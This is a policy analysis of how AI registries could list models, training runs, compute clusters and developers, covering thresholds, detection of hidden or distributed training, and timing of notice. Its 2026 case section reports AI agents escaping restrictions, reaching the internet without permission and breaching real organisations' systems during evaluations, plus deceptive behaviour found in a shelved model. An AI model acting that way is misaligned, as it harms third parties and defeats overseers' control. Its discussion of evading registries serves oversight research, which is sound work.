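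A registry has to add up the compute from successive runs on the same weights. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, neither run reaches 10^26, but together they use 1.2 × 10^26.

The guidelines contain no specific rule for restarts. Suppose a hardware failure on day 50 of the example run forces the developer to resume from a checkpoint saved on day 48. The two lost days used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer could argue that they contributed nothing to the finished model. Whether they are counted hardly matters, because they make up about 2% of the total and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%.

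An abandoned run is more serious. If the developer gives up after 60 days and starts again with new weights, the failed run has used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer could probably leave that compute out of the second model's total by counting the run as an experiment that contributed only knowledge. A registry of runs should list the failed run separately, since its weights may still exist and someone could continue training them.

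Leaving out smaller experiments keeps the list short but also leaves out a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference. The entries would therefore account for only a minority of such a company's computation.

Because of the 30% margin, an honest estimate near a threshold can fall on the wrong side of it. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the European threshold. A registrar could solve this by requiring an entry for any estimate above 7.7 × 10^24, the lowest figure whose margin reaches the threshold.

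### Where a cluster ends

Chips form a cluster if they can work on one job together. They can do this even over slow links, though less efficiently, so a rule has to specify a minimum connection speed. Suppose an operator has two buildings with 60,000 H100s each. Each building has a theoretical peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, below the reporting threshold of 10^20 in the rule the US proposed in 2024. Together they have about 1.2 × 10^20, so the operator has to report them only if the cable between the buildings makes them one cluster. The rule must also state whether the minimum speed applies to each machine's connection or, as in MIRI's draft treaty, to the total bandwidth between machines.

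Developers already train across clusters. *GPT-4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the model needed more computing power than one cluster could provide. A registry could list linked sites as separate clusters, record the links between them, and apply the threshold to their combined speed. Operators would not have to merge or split entries each time they changed a connection.

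Rented capacity also complicates the count. A cloud company might rent 150,000 networked chips to 30 customers, 5,000 each. If the definition depends on what the hardware can do, the company has one cluster and files one entry. If it depends on who is using the chips, there are 30 small clusters, and the list changes whenever a contract ends. The hardware definition is much easier to follow, but if a developer rents 60,000 H100s from each of two cloud companies, neither company may know about the other, so only the developer could report the combination.

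The capacity of a cluster with several types of chips can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The Commission's method for estimating training compute averages the peak speeds of the different types, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If a building contains 40,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast, the average chip is 1.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 60,000 chips count as 90,000 H100-equivalents.

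Whether a cluster meets a threshold in operations per second can depend on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but about 50,000 at 8 bits. An operator with 60,000 would have to register if the rule counted 8-bit operations, but not if it counted 16-bit operations. A rule can prevent this ambiguity by naming a format or by using Total Processing Performance, as MIRI's draft does.

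The number format matters less for a run's total compute, because training a given model on given data takes about the same number of operations in either format. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally. But a developer that estimates the total from its hardware must use the peak speed for the format it trained in. If the example run used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that mistakenly used the 16-bit speed would report half of that.

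### How long a threshold lasts

A definition can stay clear but no longer cover the systems lawmakers had in mind. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was then the most suitable metric for choosing which models to examine. Developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben found that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. Compute still helped predict average performance across many tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

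For example, Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5's final training run had probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Counting experiments as well, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

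For about a year, OpenAI's best-known model had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was older and weaker. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra did come from OpenAI's largest run so far, so very large runs still produce leading models.

Better algorithms have a more gradual effect. McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight or nine months, while Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. The two rates give similar results over two years.

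| Estimate of progress | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years to match 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every nine months | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold each year | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a registry with a threshold of 10^26 would list a model in its first year and, two years later, miss an equally capable one trained with a ninth of the compute. These rates are long-run averages, so they may not predict any particular year. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold reduction in compute to reasoning techniques alone, enough to lower a requirement of 10^26 to 10^25.

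Growth in spending, by contrast, adds models to the list. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

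Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on the registry's purpose. Erben and colleagues want the registry to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as the largest runs grow. If a government wants to know about every model that could help with a particular kind of attack, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, so a registry with both aims would eventually need two thresholds.

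### Revisions, tests and several triggers

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold on a schedule. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year and linking it to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of their size. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi reported two months later that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one.

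An automatic formula would avoid such delays, but developers could not apply it if the size of the largest run was secret. The threshold would also rise tenfold in about 17 months if the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Registrants could cope if the registrar published the current threshold and held each run to the one in force when it began.

Capability tests would account for models like GPT-5, which are more capable than their compute suggests. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a statistical method that condenses results from a diverse set of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a few measures of general ability. Regulators could use these measures to identify the most capable models.

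Tests are less helpful to a developer that needs to know its duties in advance, because it can't test a model before training it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, warns that benchmarks can't provide legal certainty because models reach the top scores too fast and new benchmarks replace old ones too often. It supports using compute for now, with a capability-based alternative. The EU's own standard is a further difficulty because it covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones, a level that the European Commission confirms is not fixed. The same model might qualify if finished in January but not if finished in June.

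A registry that uses several triggers misses fewer dangerous models, but it can give honest developers more to work out. Under McKernon and colleagues' four conditions, a developer has to judge, among other things, whether its training data is mainly about a high-risk field. The EU divides the work better, because providers check one number they can calculate themselves against a threshold, and the Commission judges the harder cases below that threshold.

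A definition works in practice if different people who apply it to the same facts reach the same answer. A registrar could test this before a law takes effect by giving several teams the same training records and asking each for the number of entries and the total compute. The rule would need rewriting if one team found two models and another found five, or if their compute totals differed by more than the permitted margin.

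The one-third rule needs a different test. Pacchiardi and colleagues call for experiments that measure how different kinds and sizes of alteration affect a model's behaviour. If alterations that used 5% of the original compute often changed a model's abilities as much as those that used 40%, one third would be a poor threshold.

Once a registry is running, its decisions provide further evidence about whether the threshold is right. If the regulator often had to add dangerous models that fell below the threshold, that would suggest that the threshold is too high or that compute is the wrong measure. If many providers successfully argued that their models should not be included, the threshold would probably be too low. The Commission could publish counts of both for the EU's list. These would be more informative from now on than in the Act's first year, because the Commission could not fine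 providers for failing to notify it until 2 August 2026.

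## Which unit is hardest to keep off the registry

Even when the filing rules are clear, officials need a way to find companies that don't file. Large compute clusters are the hardest to keep off a registry, because outsiders can see the building, trace the chips and notice the electricity use. Models are the easiest, because a company can use one internally for as long as it likes. Training runs fall in between, and how easily a developer can hide one depends largely on whether it rents its chips from another company.

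| Unit | How it could go unregistered | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company uses it only internally | Employees, inspections of the developer |
| Training run | The developer doesn't declare it, or divides it between providers | Employees, cloud companies' records, monitoring of known clusters |
| Compute cluster | The owner conceals the site, or spreads the chips over many sites | Satellite images, electricity use, customs and bank records, chip tracking, employees |
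| Developer | It sells nothing and officials don't know its name | Bank records, cloud companies' customer checks, employees |

### Models and runs inside a company

A finished model is easy to keep off the registry because it is a set of files, stored on servers the company would have anyway. Hadfield and colleagues wanted customers to ask for proof of registration, but a model used only inside the company has no customers to ask for it.

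*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Two of them, insider reports and inspections of developers, are also the most likely to reveal an undeclared model. Inspectors could interview important staff, examine documents and training records, and perhaps review code. But they would have to know which organisation to visit, so they would miss a project at one that nobody had identified as an AI developer.

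Insiders can report any of the four units, and governments can pay them to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. But under New York's AI law, the daily fines for a full year without registration total only $365,000. A 30% share would be about $110,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. A government that wanted to rely on insiders would have to set the reward separately from the fine.

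An employer might also try to stop its staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If inspectors routinely talk to many people, an employee who reports something is less likely to stand out.

An undeclared training run on a company's own chips is almost as hard to notice as an undeclared model. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power meters can help tell training from inference (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). This only helps at a site that officials already monitor.

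### Training across several sites

The case for registering clusters assumes that frontier training needs one very large site. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and until recently this required the very fast connections inside a single cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains why this is changing.

Developers can train several copies of a model at once, each on a different part of the data. Each copy adjusts its own weights, and the developer then combines the adjustments so that the copies match again. With newer methods, the copies exchange far less data, often by a factor of as much as 500. Sites far apart could then train one model together, possibly over connections no faster than an ordinary internet link. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, but neither company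 has published the distances between its data centres.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish this *distributed* training, which one organisation coordinates, from *decentralised* training, in which many volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A distributed run still has a developer who can file a registry entry and answer questions, but a fully decentralised run might have nobody who could register or stop it. By mid-2025 no project was fully decentralised. Start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these models performed worse than others of similar size.

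Most companies that spread their training across several sites do so for lawful reasons. The largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to find in one place. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, recommends distributed training to European governments. It notes that electricity companies are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one. Several countries could also share the benefits of hosting the sites, which would make political agreement easier.

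At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation across all its clusters, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Each European cluster alone has too few chips for frontier work. If all the chips worked on one job at 40% utilisation, and the slower links between sites caused no delay, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. Yet a registry with a high threshold might list none of them if it ignored those links.

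A registrar therefore can't treat dispersed chips as a sign of cheating. If cluster entries must list links to other sites, an undeclared link would be the violation. Officials would also have reason to track chips, not just look for large buildings, because a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as a run on one site. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most computing power to stay ahead.

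### MIRI's memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a study that found that dispersed training is a real problem for cluster thresholds. The draft treaty already covered networked chips, but an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger network.

MIRI responded by adding a memory threshold. The definition now covers any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, which holds a model's weights during training. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much, at 80 gigabytes each. This brings in clusters with a lot of memory for their speed, so a hidden network would need more and smaller sites, and somebody would be more likely to notice one. But some universities and small companies would have to register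 clusters that were previously exempt.

MIRI also relies on three other safeguards:

- **Chip tracking.** When the treaty begins, governments would locate most existing AI chips and follow them from then on, which would leave few chips for a secret network.
- **Whistleblowers.** Technicians would have to visit the sites to set up and maintain them, and the treaty would reward and protect anyone who reported the work.
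- **Challenge inspections.** The United States or China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for challenge inspections, since it lets members call for an inspection at short notice. MIRI concludes that a secret network would be highly unlikely to stay hidden. This seems reasonable if the first count of chips is nearly complete, but chips that governments missed at the start would not appear in any later record. The study also extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody had tried. A national registry without a treaty would have the definition but no international tracking or inspections, so mainly honest operators would file under the memory limit.

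### Satellite and thermal images

Governments can search for undeclared clusters without the host country's permission. Wasil and colleagues point out that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, enough to reveal specialised cooling units and equipment deliveries. Infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments have told it and to plan inspections.

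Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much outsiders can learn this way. It lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and then the number of chips. Where they could compare their estimates with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. In principle, though, the true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate.

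Epoch AI has used the method in China, where companies publish less. Its *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers concluded that one building was operating by June 2025 because an image showed coloured streaks on its cooling fans, a sign that they were turning. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. However, Huawei was not hiding the site, and construction began with an official ceremony.

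Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* accounted for about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. Its *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites by September 2026.

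These percentages are not a detection rate, because the researchers usually start from an announcement, a news report or a permit, and mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024. Some of the missing capacity is in places where they never looked. They can estimate how much is missing only by comparing the sites with records of chip sales. A government with a chip registry could make the same comparison and then use images to look for the missing sites.

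Two of Epoch AI's discoveries come closer to a real search. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the area, found a large stretch of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. In both cases they knew roughly where to look, and the owners had not hidden the sites.

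Finding a data centre is much harder without a hint about where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are good for following construction but "not well suited" to finding data centres from scratch. Once a building is finished, little changes on the outside. Aerial photographs can still expose undeclared equipment at a known address. In April 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints.

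A registry's most serious limit is that it can miss small sites. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The 99 sites it counts on another page have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the worked example would need perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts, yet it could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

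Images also rarely show who is using the chips. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a Chinese site with about 123,000 H100-equivalents is "possibly" ByteDance's.

### Electricity, customs and bank records

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, because officials can estimate how much computation takes place in a building from how much energy reaches it. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures when electricity use did not match them. But Wasil and colleagues caution that rough measurements may reveal only large violations. A factory can use as much power as a cluster, and a data centre beside its own power plant may take little from the public grid.

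If a country imports its chips, officials could compare customs records with what the declared clusters need. A large surplus would suggest an undeclared cluster. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already makes similar checks on arms exports before and after delivery. The method is weaker for countries that make their own chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend processors, so records of imported AI chips would reveal little about it. The comparison would also miss chips imported before the checks began.

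Large clusters cost enough for banks to notice. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site has cost $6.4 billion so far. Governments could require banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious payments. One such report in the early 2010s led to several arrests in an international bribery case and the seizure of more than $100 million. But shell companies can obscure who is buying, and a government that builds its own secret cluster can keep the payments away from foreign banks.

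These methods fail in different circumstances, so they work better together. Late in 2026, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* described a planned site of roughly one gigawatt, based on information from people familiar with the project, not from the Chinese developer. They revealed the plan before the site was due to open, and satellites can now follow the construction. A registrar with limited staff would do well to use tips and trade records first to choose where to look, then images to confirm what is there.

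### What cloud companies can notice

When a developer rents chips, the supplier knows how many the developer is using. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies already record most of what a regulator would need. Their bills show which machines a customer had and for how long. The companies also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep their equipment working. They can do all this without reading the customer's code or data.

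A cloud company could report any customer whose total use passed a threshold, but a developer might stay below it by using several providers or accounts one after another. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a customer who rents 35,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. At that rate, the customer would pass it in less than three months. A rule could require the provider to report any customer working that fast, and the registrar could then ask whether the job had started or would continue elsewhere.

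The rate reveals less if a developer uses several providers at once, because each provider sees only part of the work. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might notice unusual traffic between its machines and other sites, but newer training methods produce less of this traffic. Combining providers' records would work better. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much computation each cloud provider has supplied to each customer, and says the audits would probably need a system for sharing information between providers.

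A registry could track how many chips a customer rents across several cloud companies. The companies compete and may not want to show one another their customer lists, but each could report to the registrar, who would add up the figures. If three companies each reported 12,000 H100s for the same customer, the registrar would see 36,000. This works only if the reports identify the customer correctly. Heim and colleagues suggest investigating who really owns the few companies that rent enough chips for frontier training.

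The registrar would also need to know which customers were training models, since many rent chips to run finished models. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software classified AI jobs with 95% accuracy from technical data about the machines. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 customers who were not training models, officials would have 50 false leads to follow. Customers may also try to disguise their work. Seferis and Fist argue that regulators can detect divided runs, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that their argument depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines.

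Cloud records are weakest when the developer and the provider are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own chips, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves. Several of the largest developers own data centres or work closely with one provider. Reports from cloud companies would therefore be most useful for detecting runs by developers that rent from independent suppliers, as long as customers couldn't avoid the rules by renting in countries without similar ones.

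### How to test these claims

Most of the evidence on finding clusters comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. A government could get better evidence by running trial searches for unannounced data centres that it already knows about. It would give a search team a region and the usual images and records, but no addresses. It would then measure what share of the sites the team found at each size, how long the search took, and how many warehouses and factories the team mistook for data centres.

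The results for sites of 10 to 15 megawatts would matter most. If search teams found most of them, a government could enforce a threshold of around 10,000 H100s with its existing means. If they found only sites above 100 megawatts, the government would need chip tracking or a higher threshold. Wasil and colleagues also suggest exercises of several rounds, in which one team looks for weaknesses in the system and another works out how to detect them. Officials would have to keep the details confidential.

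Cloud companies could take part in a similar trial. With their managers' agreement, testers would split an authorised training job among several providers, and the registrar would try to identify it from the combined reports. The number of innocent customers suspected would matter as much as whether the registrar found the job.

To test whether inspectors can find undeclared models, a developer could give an independent auditor a sealed list of every model it uses internally. Inspectors would then try to reconstruct the list from interviews and company records. A company that volunteers is probably easier to inspect than one with something to hide, so finding most of the models would not prove much. But if inspectors missed many models even at a cooperative company, a registry of models could not depend on inspections to find the undeclared ones.

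## Which unit gives the earliest warning

Even a complete registry gives no warning if its entries arrive after the harm. But the entries that can arrive first contain the least information about what a model will be able to do. An operator that registers a cluster early may not know which models will train there, and a run's planned compute allows only a rough forecast of the model's abilities. Test results can't be registered until there is a model to test.

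### From cleared land to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how far apart these entries can be. The data centre company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 there. Axios reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a Stargate site in Texas. That site was almost certainly Abilene, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no computing power online in July 2026 at the next Texas site, 20 kilometres away.

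The construction dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements. The opening dates are estimates.

| Date | Event | Registry that could have received an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Builders start clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | Clusters, if the duty starts with construction |
| 15 April 2025 | Notice date under the US rule proposed in 2024 | Clusters, if operators report plans for the next six months |
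| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 is fully operational | Clusters, if the duty starts with operation |
| Between June 2025 and April 2026 | OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 | Runs, before training starts |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Models, if the duty starts with release |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra | Runs, before training starts |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announces worrying results from tests of Astra | Models, if the duty starts with internal testing |
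| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | Models, if the duty starts with release |

A registry that listed clusters when construction began would have included Abilene 16 months before Building 1 opened and almost 23 months before GPT-5.5 came out. Registering other large sites at that stage would give similar notice, since Epoch AI finds that the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years. A registry that listed buildings only once they were fully operational could have missed the first training runs at Abilene. In July 2025, a month after the first chips arrived, OpenAI said it had recently begun early training there, according to the American Public Power Association.

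OpenAI has given only rough clues about the dates of the two main runs. GPT-5.5's training at Abilene can't have started before the first chips arrived in June 2025. Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 holds about 50,000, so the run probably didn't reach full size until Building 2 opened in late December. A registry of planned runs might therefore have received Astra's entry eight months or more before the release, or much later if OpenAI started the run in the spring.

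The cluster entry would have contained an address, an owner and a planned capacity, but nothing about either model. One cluster can also serve many training runs. NVIDIA reports that the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, which it set up with OpenAI, completed several large runs. The owner may also not be the developer using the cluster. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

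The run entry would have shown that OpenAI was planning its largest run so far. It couldn't have included Astra's most important ability, because OpenAI discovered it late. On 7 August, 27 days before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

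Early notice is still useful because it gives officials time to prepare. If they had known in the spring about the planned run, they could have booked specialists to test the model and asked OpenAI to send its cyber results as soon as it had them. A registry could require developers to add test results to a run's entry as they get them, while they are still deciding whether to release the model. Developers could also test checkpoints during training to get some results earlier.

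### Why quarterly reports arrive too late

The quarterly notices under the US rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the past quarter and future plans. The plans were essential because a cluster just large enough to meet the rule's threshold can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so a run could start and finish between notices. Abilene soon became much faster than that. According to Mondaq, BIS was unsure about the quarterly schedule and particularly wanted comments on it.

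| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 23 days |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 11 days |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 6 days |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 4 days |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 3 days |

These times assume that every chip works on one job, but OpenAI probably uses some to serve customers. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the shortest possible time for a training run of a given size has halved just as often. The Shackelford site, with a projected 3.6 million H100-equivalents, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 hours.

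Suppose a rule required reports only on past activity, and the report for January to March was due on 15 April. A 29-day run would still be going on that date only if it had started in the last two weeks of March. If developers start runs evenly through the quarter, officials would hear about roughly one in six of these runs before it ended. They would never hear in time about a run shorter than 15 days, and since December 2025 a run of 10^26 FLOP at Abilene would be that short.

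The largest runs use more than 10^26 FLOP and can last for months. About five in six 90-day runs would still be under way when the report arrived. But by then the developer might have used most of the planned compute, and officials would still need time to ask questions. More frequent reports would help with long runs but not with very short ones, because even a weekly report could arrive after a three-day run had ended.

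Only notice of planned runs solves this problem, but regulators would then have to decide how far ahead developers must file. BIS would have given companies 30 days to answer its questions. If it took two weeks to write them, it would need about 45 days' notice to have the answers before training began. Making developers wait that long would be a heavy burden in such a fast-moving industry. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4. A waiting period would also make registration feel like licensing, even if no official could refuse an entry.

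A lighter rule would require developers to file within a few days of deciding on a run, and always before it starts. A run on 100,000 chips takes long planning, so officials would usually get weeks of notice without delaying anyone. A developer that needed a quick run to repair a dangerous flaw could file and start on the same day. The rule depends on developers honestly reporting when they decided, which officials could check against internal approvals and chip reservations.

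### Three cases from 2026

A model can cause harm during training or internal testing, before any customer uses it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Two breaches and a cancelled release in 2026 show which registries would have listed the models involved, and whether listing them would have helped.

| Case | Registry of released models | Registry of planned runs | Registry of clusters |
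|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | No entry for the main model | Probably an entry; a warning only with incident reports | An entry for the hardware; no warning |
| Anthropic's internal model breaches a company | No entry | Possibly an entry; no warning | An entry for the hardware; no warning |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No entry | Probably an entry; a reason to ask questions | An entry for the hardware; no warning |

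The table assumes that the training passed the run registry's threshold. Neither company has published the compute figures needed to check.

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as a prototype it had never intended to release, so a registry of released models would never have listed it. An entry for Sol could have contained useful evidence about cyber skills, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models like it were increasingly able to carry out long, complex attacks. But the entry would not have shown that OpenAI was testing a similar, more capable model.

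According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning runs for several new research models in May and June, and one of these models later drove the breach. A registry of planned runs could have listed that model's run weeks before the breach. But an entry with only dates and a compute figure would have looked routine, especially as the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

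In late May, during those runs and about six weeks before the breach, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. If developers had been required to add such incidents to a run's register entry within days, officials might have asked OpenAI to stop and investigate. But a reporting duty depends on staff recognising that an incident should be reported, and the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the earlier behaviour was.

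The quarterly calendar would have worked badly here. The 15 April notice could have included the runs only if OpenAI had planned them by then. Otherwise, OpenAI would not have had to report them until the next notice, due on 15 July, two days after the main intrusion. BIS would have sent its questions after that, and the answers might not have arrived until the second half of August.

The cluster's entry would have given no warning, because the same machines had been doing ordinary work for months. The breach happened during an evaluation, so much of the computation was inference, and even a perfect record of training runs would not have listed the evaluation. A registry would need separate questions about dangerous tests, including which safeguards the developer had switched off and who had checked that the model could not reach the internet.

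After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a test model for internal research had each gained access to real organisations' systems. The first breaches happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July. A registry of released models might have listed Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, depending on the dates of the tests, but not the internal model.

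A registry of runs might have listed the internal model's training, but this entry would not have warned of the breach either. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the test environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between them had left it connected. If Anthropic had been required to report on a form whether the environment had internet access, it would have given the wrong answer in good faith. An independent check of the connection before the test would have been more useful than an earlier entry.

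The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. If one of them had found the intrusion first, a registry that included internal models could have helped investigators work out which company to call. That would still have been valuable, but it would have come after the harm, too late to serve as a warning.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so a registry of released models would have had no entry for it, but a registry of training runs probably would have. The large run that OpenAI delayed in August was for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI has not said whether it produced GPT-6.1 Astra.

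A registry entry for that run would have shown officials that OpenAI was about to give much more training to a model that already had critical cyber capabilities, which is a good reason to ask for test results before and during the run. The entry would not have predicted the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI later found, and OpenAI's tests worked without a registry. Officials might still want to know that the weights exist, because the company could keep using the model internally or train it further.

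These cases support registering each model at its first internal use, including testing. That rule would have covered all the models involved, whether or not their developers planned to release them. It would not replace notice of planned training runs, because OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their restrictions during training. The notice and the model's registration could share a number, so that a developer would add to one file as a project moved from planning to training to testing.

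### False alarms, changed plans and secrets

The earlier a company has to file, the more often it will file plans that it never carries out. Fermi, an American company, promised investors an 11-gigawatt data centre campus in Amarillo, Texas, and later raised the figure to 17 gigawatts. It expected to open the first buildings by April 2026. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reported that the company had not started building them, although its website described the initial phase of construction as complete. An official who relied on the plan would have prepared for a site more than ten times the size of the one in Abilene.

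*GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, similarly warns that the planned systems in its database may change and are less certain than existing ones. A registry can reduce false alarms by marking each cluster as planned, under construction or operating, and by counting its capacity only after its chips arrive. A false alarm in a registry mainly wastes officials' time. It does less harm than in most warning systems because an entry does not by itself stop anyone from building a cluster or training a model.

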